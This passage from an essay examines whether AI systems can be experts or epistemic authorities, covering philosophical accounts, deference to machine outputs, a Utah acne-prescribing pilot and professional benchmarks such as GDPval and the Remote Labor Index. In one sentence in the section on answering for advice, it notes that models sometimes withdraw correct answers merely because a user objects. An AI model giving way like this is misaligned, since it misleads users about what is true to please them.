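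Their claim about originality has held up less well. They say that models match a doctoral student at searching the literature but not at original thought, and that they fail as soon as a new kind of question goes beyond what people have written. The proofs of autumn 2026 contradict this, since at least one of them, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, relied on a completely new construction.

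Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics is a special case. They allow that machines may contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, in which everyone agrees on the methods and progress comes from solving large numbers of set puzzles. Mathematicians do agree about what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne also say that work in such sciences is limited by time and resources, not by the need for creativity. That poorly describes work on a conjecture that specialists had failed to settle for two decades. Either mathematics is hypernormal and such sciences need original thought, or it isn't and machines can contribute outside them.

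People usually gain the expertise to contribute to mathematics by spending years among mathematicians. By Collins's definition, a system that settles open problems has at least some contributory expertise, but it didn't acquire it that way. It may also take little part in the discussion that follows its proofs. Chuma and colleagues report Terence Tao's observation that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations, partly because the people who prompted the AI can't answer questions about the result. The AI might be able to answer them, but someone would have to include it in the discussion.

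Collins and Thorne have a stronger argument where there is no proof to check and the relevant opinions aren't yet in writing. When a strange signal appears in a detector, physicists have to decide within days whose explanation to pursue, and they rely partly on what they know about one another. A model that saw only that week's emails would have less information than Collins had in 2015, because he knew 20 of the 45 senders. With ten years of the group's messages, it might learn which physicists are usually right, but they would have to give it access.

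## Expertise as a social role, and the authority of machines

On some accounts, being an expert is a position that other people give you. If physicists read a model's analyses of strange signals for years but never treated it as a colleague, it would not be an expert on these accounts, however good the analyses were.

### A badge from other people

The philosopher Christian Quast quotes several accounts of expertise as a social role in *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise*. Ben Martin called expertness "an ascribed quality, a badge" that only a client can give you. Neil Agnew and colleagues required at minimum that at least one reasonably large group of people consider you an expert.

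Ordinary language gives this reputational view some support. Someone's CV might say that she worked for four years as an expert on gender equality at the United Nations. She presumably didn't become competent on her first day or stop being competent on her last, so "expert" here is a job title. People can also complain, without contradicting themselves, that none of the experts on a panel knew anything about the subject.

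But reputation can't be all there is to expertise. In 2023 an English court jailed Zholia Alemi, who had worked as a psychiatrist for about two decades with a forged medical degree. Hospitals employed her and patients relied on her, so on the reputational view she was an expert until the truth came out. People instead concluded that they had been wrong about her all along, which they could not have been if reputation were enough to make someone an expert.

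It's also hard to say what people believe when they consider someone an expert. If they believe only that others consider her an expert, we have to ask what those others believe, and so on without end. Goldman avoids this regress by explaining reputation in terms of competence. For him, a reputational expert is someone widely believed to have real expertise, whether or not she has it.

The reputational view gives odd results when applied to machines. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, many people now grant authority to generative AI for tasks such as summarising patient consultations and assessing job applications. People don't usually regard calculators this way. The view would therefore count a chatbot as an expert but not a calculator, although the calculator makes far fewer mistakes at its own job.

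### What an expert can do for others

Goldman (2018) proposed a social definition of an expert that doesn't depend on reputation. He defined an expert as someone with the capacity to help other people, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks in a domain when they couldn't do so alone. A surgeon who moved to a new country yesterday can meet this definition even if nobody there has heard of her. Similarly, Di Nucci (2025) argues in *Trusting Experts?* that nobody has to actually trust an expert. The expert does have to be trustworthy, but he thinks this is too obvious to be interesting.

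Croce objected that this definition includes too many people, such as a grandmother who knows a little zoology. It also has trouble with an expert who can no longer communicate.

The first case is someone who won't communicate. A retired toxicologist tells her new neighbours that she used to sell insurance, and she never answers questions about poisons. She has no reputation among them, but she could help them if she wanted to, so Goldman's definition counts her as an expert, which seems right.

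Suppose a stroke leaves a cardiologist's mind clear but takes away every means of communicating. She can still follow a colleague's presentation and notice that he has misread a scan. But she can't help anyone, so on Goldman's definition she seems to have stopped being an expert. Surgeons then give her an implant that turns her brain activity into words, and the next morning she gives excellent advice, though she has learned no more cardiology. The natural explanation is that she was an expert throughout but couldn't show it.

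(Goldman could say that she had the capacity to help all along and the stroke only blocked it. But then "the capacity to help" seems to be just another name for what she knows.)

The same reasoning applies to a language model whose developer has trained it to refuse every medical question, or has never let anyone outside the company use it. If the model could diagnose patients well, these restrictions limit whom it helps without taking away that ability.

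### Competence, role and service

Quast distinguishes three things the word "expertise" can refer to: competence itself, what competence produces (as when a German ministry commissions "an expertise" on how climate change will affect shipping on the Rhine), and the role of serving other people. In his view these depend on one another, so none of them can explain the rest away.

To show that a role isn't enough, he imagines Kobe, a recognised translator from Swahili into English. Kobe always delivers brilliant translations, because he secretly pays other people to do them. He fills the role perfectly, but he has no expertise in translation, and he wouldn't gain any if all his clients found out and kept hiring him. (A freelancer who gets all her translations from a language model is in Kobe's position. Whether the model is in the position of the translators he pays is a separate question.)

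On Quast's own definition, someone is an expert only if she is "undefeatedly disposed" to provide the relevant service adequately at the moment we assess her. This seems to count even more strongly against the silent cardiologist than Goldman's definition does, since she can't advise anyone at that moment. The definition would suit a hospital deciding whom to call tonight, but it works less well as a description of what the cardiologist has, for the same reason as before.

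His earlier paper, *Expertise: A Practical Explication*, explains the concept in terms of what we need it for. Nobody has the time or ability to do everything, so people need to identify others whose abilities they can use. The paper defines an expert as an authority who is competent enough to provide difficult services reliably, who deserves the credit for them, and who is "particularly responsible" for them. An AI system that diagnoses diseases serves the purpose of the concept well, but a machine's main difficulty is meeting the responsibility condition. Kobe does not qualify as an expert because somebody else deserves the credit.

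### Authority without expertise

A system could also be an epistemic authority, a source better placed than you to get a question right, without being an expert. Lange favours a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Somebody is a recognised authority for you if you correctly believe that they are able and prepared to help you reach an intellectual goal, such as finding out the truth, because they are in a much better position than you. Alemi was not in such a position in psychiatry. The retired toxicologist is in a better position than her neighbours, but she isn't prepared to help them, so she is an expert but not an authority for them.

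Being "prepared to help" sounds like goodwill. For a program it can hardly mean more than that somebody has set it up to answer.

Lange reports a disagreement about what else an authority needs. On belief-based accounts, an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements. On functional accounts, such as the philosopher Rico Hauswald's, it only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. A program that reads chest X-rays may have no beliefs and no understanding of lungs, yet be in a much better position than you to tell whether you have pneumonia. On a functional account, it can therefore be an authority for you, even if you think experts need beliefs or understanding.

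Lange finds it so plausible that AI systems already serve as authorities that he takes this as a reason to reject belief-based accounts of authority. Someone who is sure that authorities need beliefs can instead conclude that AI systems are not authorities, so his argument will mostly persuade people who are already inclined to agree with him.

The thermometer is a problem here too, because it is better placed than you to determine the temperature. But calling it an authority is much less strange than calling it an expert. If you guess that it is 20 degrees outside and the thermometer reads 14, you drop your guess rather than settle on 17. Ferrario and colleagues allow that a person and an AI system can form a joint expert, but they are more cautious about the system alone. According to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they think AI can have only weak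 authority, and only in certain contexts.

### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that we should treat a human authority's judgement as we treat a thermometer reading, letting it replace our own reasons instead of adding it to them. Lange calls the same rule, applied to machines, "AI Preemptionism".

The main argument for replacement comes from track records. Suppose a system answers a certain type of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, you get 70% right, and your mistakes are independent of its mistakes. Then:

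- the system is right and you are wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the questions
- you are right and the system is wrong on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of the questions

If you always accept the system's answer, you will be right 90% of the time. If you stick to your own answer in half of the disagreements, picked at random, you will be right only 80% of the time.

However, this is an argument only against weighing the two answers badly. The system is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or 79%, so somebody who weighed the answers correctly would also side with it every time. When she and the system agree, the answer is right about 95% of the time, so by comparing answers she would learn when to be more confident and when to seek another opinion.

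The two rules give different answers when you know something the system doesn't. A system might recommend a drug to a woman who has just found out that she is pregnant, which isn't in her records. She may be bad at choosing drugs in general, but she has read the warning on the packet, so she is, say, 99% reliable about whether this one is safe for her. By the same arithmetic, she will be right in 92% of such disagreements, and letting the system's answer replace her reasons would be a serious mistake.

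Lange thinks replacement is especially risky with AI because a system's excellent record may lead people to assume that it has already considered everything they know. He also worries that people can get stuck with a bad authority. They may notice when a human adviser hesitates or contradicts himself, but a system may show no such signs, and it may also influence what else they read. His last objection is that people give up their own reasons and receive none in return. This applies to the program that reads X-rays, but less to a language model, which will give reasons if asked, though they may not be what produced the answer.

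Lange's alternative is to treat the machine's answer as one strong reason among others. In practice, you defer by default to a system that has proved itself, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
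- You have reasons of your own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to replacement than it sounds, because a user who finds none of these conditions accepts the answer. Someone who favours replacement could also agree about validation and bias, since both affect whether the system is an authority on the question at all. The remaining disagreement is over what you may do with your own reasons, and the pregnant woman's case suggests Lange is right about that.

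He adds that users who must watch for exceptions will keep using their skills. That is less certain, because a doctor who finds a good reason to overrule a system once in 500 cases may well stop looking. Lange himself concluded in 2025 that few AI systems would easily meet the requirements for authority, although some narrow systems for reading medical images came close.

### Is an AI system like an expert or like an instrument?

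Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, defends relying on some AI systems that nobody can fully explain by comparing this to relying on human experts. Patients usually can't follow a specialist's reasoning, but we don't think they are foolish to rely on it. A doctor could make her reasoning completely clear to a patient only by giving him something like her own training. People also leave their homes because of a hurricane forecast without knowing how forecasters produced it. Ross thinks we want AI to be transparent mainly as a sign that it is trustworthy, so if we can establish its trustworthiness in another way, we may not need transparency.

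Her argument comes to this:

1. Laypeople can reasonably defer to trustworthy experts whose reasoning they can't follow.
2. Some AI systems are, or could be, trustworthy too, although people can't follow how they work.
3. The two cases don't differ in any way that should affect deference.
4. So laypeople can reasonably defer to those AI systems.

Eloïse Boisseau disputes this family of arguments in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she denies that experts and AI systems deserve the same blind trust just because both are somewhat opaque. In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also complains that people "unscrupulously" present such systems as able to make decisions and issue diagnoses. If a program doesn't literally diagnose anything, a patient has no diagnosis to defer to, only an output that somebody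 has to interpret.

Majszak and Sartori reply that the analogy concerns authority and trust rather than expert status. This deals fairly well with the worry about words, since a thermometer's reading is a good reason to believe you have a fever even though the thermometer doesn't diagnose it. The reply is less helpful on opacity, which affects whether you should trust the system at all. A doctor's reasoning may be opaque to her patient, but other doctors can question it. Ross grants that with very complex models there may be nobody, engineer or user, who knows how much each piece of data mattered. A lender's model could in effect judge applicants by race, using their postcodes and universities, without anyone noticing.

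Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, thinks that neither comparison works. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and asks what justifies them. He rejects four answers:

- *Its record.* Networks that do equally well on test data can behave very differently in use, and tests may include too few of the unusual cases that matter.
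- *It is like a physical instrument.* In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks electrons loose in a gas and so causes the reading. Galileo could rely on his telescopes before anyone properly understood lenses, because a physical process connected the image to the sky. A network's output depends instead on a function it has learned.
- *It is like a simulation.* Scientists know which principles a simulation applies and when those principles hold. They don't know this about a trained network.
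- *It is like an expert.* A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it, but somebody must be able to check the proof. Even if a network has reasons, nobody can examine them.

Duede concludes that reliance on deep learning needs a new kind of justification. His point about experts fits the hurricane model better than the systems that proved theorems in autumn 2026, since anyone with the training can examine a proof. It also doesn't fit every human expert. The neonatal nurses who sensed infections couldn't at first say how they knew, so their colleagues couldn't examine their reasons.

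Colleagues can examine how often the nurses turn out to be right, and in what conditions. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends a similar approach to AI. He argues that when we have good evidence from past cases, the case for trusting systems we can't explain is stronger than one critic allows. Duede is right that a high test score isn't enough evidence. But if researchers have tested a system on cases like yours, including the unusual ones, you are relying on people who have evidence that it works, even if nobody can say why it gave you a particular answer.

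### Answering for advice

Quast requires experts to be responsible for their services, which could mean that they must give reasons when challenged, that they must accept blame when they are wrong, or that they can lose their licences.

Machines do best at giving reasons. A language model can respond to an objection, find an error in its own proof and replace the faulty step, although Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a generative system has no internal place where it can test, withdraw or defend a claim. A better criticism is that models sometimes withdraw correct answers just because a user objects. A doctor who did that would be giving in rather than taking responsibility for her advice.

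Blame is harder, because it is unclear what accepting blame would mean for a program. A program can print an apology, but it has no money to pay compensation and no career to lose. A company can pay, and the threat of paying may make it more careful. So people can arrange for somebody to take the blame for a machine's advice even if the machine can't.

Expertise is separate from the social role that usually accompanies it. When a medical board strikes off a surgeon for fraud, she loses her role and her right to operate, but she is just as skilled as she was the day before. Likewise, a machine that nobody can hold to account may have an expert's competence and still be unfit for an expert's job.

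### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began giving a machine part of a doctor's role. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a state-approved pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. The checks loosen in stages:

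| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approve every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Review decisions afterwards |
| 501 onwards | Check a weekly sample |

The AI's role can change between patient 100 and patient 101 without the AI getting any better at treating acne, so it helps to distinguish role from competence, as Quast does. The earlier stages are supposed to provide evidence of competence that justifies the larger role, much as a hospital supervises a new doctor less closely over time.

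That evidence is better at revealing common mistakes than rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 20, physicians would almost certainly see several among the first 100. If it made one with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance (0.999^500) that the first 500 included none. Acne treatments also usually take weeks to work, so a physician who approves a prescription the same day can judge whether she would have written it, but not whether it will help.

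For mild acne and a short list of creams, this may be good enough, because most mistakes will do little harm and patients can come back. The same numbers would be much less reassuring for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

The stages also change who can answer for a prescription. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients and can explain why. After the 500th patient, someone who has a bad reaction may find that no physician looked at her case. The company can still investigate and compensate her, and Utah can end the pilot, but nobody will be able to tell her why they thought the prescription was right for her.

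## Whether expertise can be defined at all

Every notion of expertise discussed so far fits some case badly. Denny knows thousands of true answers about physiology but isn't an expert in it. The florist who took the pill is an expert surgeon who has never practised, and Zholia Alemi filled a psychiatrist's role for two decades without the competence for it. According to Quast, the psychologist James Shanteau complained in 1992 that there were almost as many definitions of "expert" as researchers studying experts. Some philosophers have concluded that nobody should look for a definition.

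### Why the definitions keep failing

Philosophers test definitions against cases, but they disagree about the cases. Grundmann starts from eight supposed platitudes about experts and asks which definition fits them all. One is that experts needn't understand their domain. Croce thinks they must, so he will reject any definition that fits Grundmann's list.

Grundmann is more convincing when he points out that mathematicians have helped biology and economics make enormous progress without being experts in either. This counts against the view that experts are the people who can advance a field, though Croce could reply that the mathematicians lack the understanding of biology that he also requires. Grundmann's point applies to machines too, since an AI that proved a theorem economists needed wouldn't thereby know much about economies.

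Different fields also reward different abilities. An expert on the writings of Roman emperors mostly needs to know what scholars have already established. New questions, such as who wrote a newly found manuscript, are rare. A weather forecaster faces a new question every day. Eder and Brössel decline to give a single definition of expertise for a similar reason. Experts are good at different cognitive tasks, and Eder and Brössel don't want to say which tasks matter more.

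People also use the word for different purposes. A psychologist who studies memory for chess positions needs people who play very well, whether or not they can explain their moves, but a court needs a witness who can explain things to a jury. Quast finds a similar split between disciplines, with psychologists mostly treating expertise as something in a person's head and sociologists mostly treating it as a relation between people.

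Quast and Croce both try to avoid these problems by asking what experts are *for*. But Quast says they serve clients and Croce says they advance their field, so the disagreement remains, now about the purpose of experts.

### Symptoms instead of a definition

Oliver Scholz (2018), in *Symptoms of Expertise*, recommends looking for symptoms of expertise instead of a classical definition. He takes the idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used it to describe aesthetic experience. A symptom is a feature that, along with others, makes it more probable that something is present, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. For example, a fever makes flu more probable, although you can have either without the other.

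Scholz proposes understanding as one important symptom of expertise. Treating features of expertise as symptoms makes some hard cases easier. Goldman gave the example of an eighth-century physician who had many false medical beliefs but was quite plausibly still a medical expert. If true beliefs are only a symptom, he can lack many of them and still be an expert because he has other symptoms.

Quast objects that approaches of this kind tend to yield only the claim that no feature is essential, and that it is premature to settle for this before properly trying to find a definition. He allows that the first objection may not apply to Scholz, who classifies the features carefully.

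Using a list to settle disputed cases is also difficult because nobody has a separate test for expertise. Doctors know how much a fever matters because they can test for the flu virus separately. With people, we manage without such a test because we agree about enough clear cases to see which features go with being an expert. If 80% of cardiologists can explain a heart murmur clearly, compared with 2% of other people, then clear explanations are 40 times as common among cardiologists, which makes them a very good symptom of expertise.

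Now suppose that 95% of the language models that diagnose heart disease well can give a clear explanation, but so can 90% of the ones that diagnose it badly. Clear explanations are then only about 1.06 times as common among the good ones, so hearing one tells you almost nothing. We can't simply take the weights that work for people and apply them to machines. To work out new weights, we would first have to know which machines were experts. (I​n this example, diagnosing well stood in for being an expert, and a sceptic about machine expertise wouldn't allow that.)

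### Fulbright's inventory

Fulbright's Model of Expertise is the fullest inventory meant to cover people and machines alike. It has twelve skills:

- *Recall, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate* and *create* come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals from the 1950s.
- *Perceive, act, learn* and *alter* come mainly from research on intelligent agents. To alter, in this sense, is to change your own goals.
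- *Extract* means matching a situation to what you know and retrieving the relevant part, as chess masters do when they recognise a position.
- *Teach* is Fulbright's own addition.

An expert also has fourteen stores of knowledge. Four hold general knowledge, domain knowledge, common sense and episodic knowledge (memory of particular experiences). Six more hold models for recognising situations, methods for solving problems and knowledge of how to carry out tasks, each in a general and a specialised version. The last four hold the expert's goals, the importance she gives to things, the actions open to her and the states of the world she can tell apart.

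The ability to teach does not seem necessary for expertise. Grundmann imagines an expert logician who writes proofs in a private notation that nobody else can read, and such a person might be unable to teach anyone.

A bigger problem is that nearly everybody has all twelve skills. In her first week, an apprentice plumber can perceive a leak, recall what her boss said about it, act on it, learn from the result and teach her brother where to turn off the water. An expert plumber differs from her in how well he does these things, and to measure that, Fulbright falls back on Gobet's definition of experts by their results. So the inventory is more useful for describing how a machine differs from a human expert than for deciding whether the machine is an expert.

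Fulbright draws two distinctions for describing such differences. *Narrow* expertise covers a small range of tasks and *broad* expertise a large one. *Weak* expertise is getting an expert's results without understanding what you are doing, while *strong* expertise includes the understanding. (His conclusion puts this differently, and makes both distinctions depend on how fully a system uses the skills and the knowledge.)

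He applied the model to Deep Blue, to AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and to IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He found that they could perceive, analyse, evaluate and act, but only within their games, so their expertise was narrow and at best weak. He didn't count the narrowness against them much, since a plumber can be an expert without being any good at carpentry.

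His other verdicts were harsher. He wouldn't say that any of these game-playing systems could create, because a program that plays a new sequence of moves may only have stumbled on it. Programs that generated faces, music and news stories did create things, but their work was only as good as people's, and he expected experts to do better than most people. None of the game-playing systems could teach. They also lacked common sense and the kind of memories a human player has, who can tell you whom she was playing when she learned a trick and how she felt about it. Nor would AlphaGo ever form a goal unrelated to Go, such as getting a ham sandwich.

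### The same inventory in late 2026

A language-model agent now does much better. Nobody seems to have tested any one agent on all twelve skills, so the table combines evidence about several systems, some of them already old.

| Skill | Does it have it? | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Yes | Matches or beats people on tests of graduate-level science | Millière and Buckner |
| Understand | Disputed | Defined concepts correctly 94% of the time, then misclassified 28% of examples | Mancoridis and colleagues |
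| Apply | Yes | More than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases | Revell |
| Analyse | Partly | Usually ran an experiment that could reveal the fault, but then often misdiagnosed it | Gogleva and colleagues |
| Evaluate | Partly | Doesn't accurately report its confidence in an answer | Schliesser |
| Create | Yes | Found a completely new construction for a proof | Aaronson |
| Extract | Partly | Often overlooked a textbook limit on the mass of neutron stars | Collins and colleagues |
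| Teach | Yes | Has taken on the role of teacher | Bell |
| Perceive | Partly | Usually misses tone of voice and facial expressions | Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
| Learn | Disputed | Gave different answers once researchers had loaded ten papers into it | Collins and colleagues |
| Alter | Disputed | People still direct the systems | Rousse and Scapini |
| Act | Yes | Raised, lowered and blocked genes in a simulated organism | Gogleva and colleagues |

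Three of Fulbright's negative verdicts no longer hold. The verdict on creating fails because, although a program might find a new chess move by chance, it is very hard to believe that one found a long proof that way. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was also better than what people had produced, since nobody else had found one.

Fulbright complained that some systems had expertise but couldn't teach, while others were tutors without expertise. A single language model can now solve a problem and explain the solution to a beginner, though how much the beginner learns is a separate question.

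He also said that no system had reached an expert's level in work that needs a lot of general knowledge or common sense. OpenAI's o1 has since outperformed physicians at emergency diagnosis, and its successors work in too many fields to be called "narrow".

Whether a machine understands depends on which of two things Fulbright means by understanding. In his list of skills, he defines it as classifying, discussing, explaining and identifying. Researchers can test for all of these, and language models can do a good deal of each. But when he discusses AlphaGo, he asks whether it "actually" understands Go, which raises Searle's question about the Chinese room again. A language model could therefore have the skill on the list but, by his other standard, have only weak expertise.

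Memory is disputed for a similar reason. An AI agent can save notes on a task and read them a month later. A doctor with severe amnesia could do the same with a diary, and we would say that she had a record of her past rather than a memory of it. Still, if her notes were good enough, she might treat a returning patient as well as if she remembered the earlier visits.

When researchers gave GPT-5.1 fringe physics papers, it produced fringe physics, so a model can take up new material after its training. But its ordinary answers should return once the papers are removed, whereas a surgeon who has learned a technique from a book still knows it without the book. Developers can make a change last by training the model again. People dispute whether the model has then learned or its developers have replaced it with a better one.

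An agent told to organise lunch might well form the goal of getting a ham sandwich, but somebody else gave it the goal of organising lunch. Fulbright wants experts to be able to change their goals as they develop, and choosing the steps towards somebody else's goal is only part of that.

### Four ways of being the same

People who argue about whether a machine has the same expertise as a person can have four different things in mind:

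- *The same results.* The machine gets as many answers right. Lange relies on this when he bases the authority of some AI systems on their demonstrated reliability.
- *The same function.* The machine does the same job for the people who rely on it. Majszak and Sartori rely on this when they compare AI with experts as a possible source of authority and trust.
- *The same inner workings.* The machine gets its answers from the same sort of understanding and abilities. *Experts or Authorities?* relies on the lack of these to deny that AI systems are experts.
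- *The same social standing.* Other people recognise the machine as an expert and treat it as one. The accounts of expertise as a badge, which *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise* quotes and rejects, depend on this.

A machine can match the thing it is compared with in one way and not in another. A dialysis machine does a kidney's job, but works differently and less well. The hurricane model predicts storm tracks more accurately than the forecasters, but it doesn't serve the same function, because their forecasts also have to be steady.

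People who use "expertise" in different senses aren't necessarily contradicting one another. They go wrong only if they move from one sense to another without an argument. For example, a weather model's better forecasts don't by themselves show that it understands storms, but the fact that it works in an unfamiliar way isn't enough reason to ignore them.

*Experts or Authorities?* makes the second kind of move when it says that any obligation to rely on AI arises because the hybrid of person and machine is superior, not from the machine's accuracy alone. This requires the premise that only something with an expert's abilities can give you such an obligation. But you ought to believe a good thermometer over your own guess about the temperature, even though a thermometer has none of those abilities.

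### Changing the concept or reasoning "as if"

Philosophers who want to apply words like "authority" and "testimony" to machines can change what the words mean. Bell gives two examples. Rico Hauswald redefines an authority as, roughly, anything that indicates a truth strongly enough that you should believe it. Ori Freiman coins the term "AI-testimony" for output that states or implies something, is produced without direct human involvement, and strikes people as similar to human testimony.

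Bell thinks Hauswald's definition is too broad and Freiman's too narrow. Hauswald's makes a tree's rings an authority on its age. To test Freiman's, Bell imagines a student who has several language models each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor sees that a machine wrote it, but still learns something about Soviet media. This looks like a good example of AI-testimony, but it may not count under Freiman's definition because a human picked the essay.

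Bell's main complaint is that new definitions don't solve the hard problem of deciding whom to believe. If two AI systems give you conflicting advice, knowing that both are "authorities" doesn't help you choose between them.

Bell's alternative is to reason as if the machine were a human testifier, meaning a person who tells you things, without claiming that it is one. This draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science, and goes in three steps:

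1. Find features of human experts that have counterparts in the machine.
2. Check that these features are what make your conclusion true of human experts.
3. Check that no known difference between people and machines gets in the way.

When two human experts disagree, you can compare their track records, look for bias and ask which of them other experts side with. These checks help show who is likely to be right. Machines have track records too, and gaps in their training data can act like a bias. The checks don't depend on whether the adviser has beliefs or is sincere, so Bell concludes that they also work for machines.

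Eder and Brössel point out that agreement among experts is good evidence only if the experts are independent enough of one another. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text, including its mistakes, so you can't count their answers as two separate opinions. Bell's method can account for this because it lets you adjust the person you imagine. For an AI that speaks to patients without emotion, Bell suggests imagining a nurse who lacks the usual emotional responses. For two similar language models, we could imagine two doctors who learned everything from the same flawed textbook.

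Bell concedes that the method doesn't suit questions about how developers must build or train a language model for its answers to deserve belief, since people have nothing comparable. But the method seems better than a new definition for deciding when to rely on a machine, because you only have to compare the features that matter to that decision.

Bell suggests that there may be no fact about what an "epistemic authority" is, because philosophers made up the category for their own purposes. This argument is less convincing for "expert", an ordinary word that people used long before philosophers tried to define it.

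The meanings of ordinary words do change, however. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for a person who did calculations. People began to call machines computers because the machines did the same job, without waiting for proof that they understood arithmetic. Nobody took the new use to mean that a machine should be paid or blamed for errors.

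## How AI is tested against human professionals

It was easy to see that a machine could do a human computer's job, but it is much harder to tell whether one can do a lawyer's or a doctor's. Researchers therefore give an AI system and some professionals the same test and compare the scores. The usual argument then runs like this:

1. The system does as well as professionals on the test.
2. The test represents the professionals' work.
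3. So the system can do the work.
4. So the system has professional expertise.

An AI that outscores professionals on a test may still lack their expertise. The professionals may have been the wrong people for the comparison, or may have worked without their usual tools. The test may cover only a small part of the work. Even if the AI can do the work, that amounts to expertise only on some accounts of expertise.

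### What an exam score means

A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures what people say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the same Meehl who compared clinicians with formulas, set out the idea in 1955. You can't compare a person's score on an anxiety test directly with her anxiety, but you can check predictions that should hold if the test measures anxiety. For example, people should score higher just before an operation than on holiday. The more of these predictions come true, the more reason you have to trust the test.

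A test can leave out part of the quality it is meant to measure, or it can measure something else as well. A written driving test, for example, leaves out steering and partly measures how well people read.

Written exams work tolerably well for doctors and lawyers, largely because of the experience candidates have gained outside the exam room. Someone who passes a medical exam has usually also spent years on hospital wards, so her score is a sign of many abilities that the exam didn't test, which a language model's score is not. Models also now score so high on these exams that the results no longer distinguish between them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) already described medicine's multiple-choice tests as saturated in this way.

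Even an undisputed exam score can give a misleading comparison. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, argued that this ranking relied on a February sitting, when many candidates have failed the previous July. Martínez estimated that the same score was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among people who passed. Compared with those who passed, GPT-4's score on the essays alone was at about the 15th percentile.

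GPT-4 is long out of date, and its successors would do much better, but its answers were the same in all these rankings. Only the *human baseline* changed, meaning the people researchers compare an AI system with and the conditions those people work under.

### Single tasks from real jobs

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on pieces of work rather than exam questions. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. A typical task includes instructions and some files, and requires a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's product with a human professional's, without knowing which is which.

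When the test launched in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and later models have presumably scored higher.

Because the "won or tied" score counts ties, a machine exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called 10% of the pairs ties, it would win 45% and lose 45%, for a score of 55%. So 47.6% was slightly further below equality than it looks. GPT-5.2's score is above equality unless graders called more than about 40% of the pairs ties.

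This is a good human baseline because the people had long experience in the job, used their normal tools, and had their work judged by others who do the job for a living. The judgments were still partly a matter of taste, since two graders who looked at the same pair agreed only about 71% of the time.

The test is weaker as a sample of the work, because somebody has already decided what needs doing, written it down and collected the files, which is the difficult part of many jobs. GPT-5's results got worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving it to work out more about where to find data and how to present it. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* lists other omissions, such as meetings, lunchtime gossip about the industry and the trust that builds up between professionals and their clients. OpenAI itself acknowledged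 that "most jobs are more than just a collection of tasks".

Nobody needs gossip to write a good legal brief, so GDPval is decent evidence of how well AI can write one. It is weaker evidence of how well AI can do a lawyer's whole job.

### Whole projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index at almost the same time (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It uses complete freelance projects instead, in areas including architecture, video, 3D design, data analysis and web applications. The projects typically took a freelancer more than ten hours. Human evaluators compare each AI's product with a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

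In October 2025 the best AI agent successfully completed 2.5% of the projects in one benchmark. On another benchmark, within a few weeks of that result, AI performed nearly as well as professionals.

By July 2026 the automation rate had risen to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of Fable 5's projects were missing from the results, but The Decoder reports that it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all of them. Stronger models have come out since.

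The failures aren't always obvious. Fable 5 designed a ring that was clearly better than earlier attempts but looked unprofessional close up. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the building, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show still had faults. A client who saw only the picture would have missed them.

Part of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from their subjects. Mazeika and colleagues' projects include a lot of video, sound and 3D design, while GDPval has more office documents, which suit a language model better. But length matters too. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each depending on the one before, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time. If it never corrects an error, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

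0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

This system would score 95% on a test of single steps and 36% on a test of whole projects, and both scores would be accurate.

A human professional who made a mistake in one step out of 20 and never noticed would do just as badly. People finish long projects because they go back and fix their mistakes. If the system caught and fixed half its errors, it would get 97.5% of steps right and complete the project 60% of the time. If it fixed four errors in five, it would complete the project 82% of the time. The ability to notice errors can therefore matter more than making slightly fewer of them, and a test with one short answer per question hardly measures that ability.

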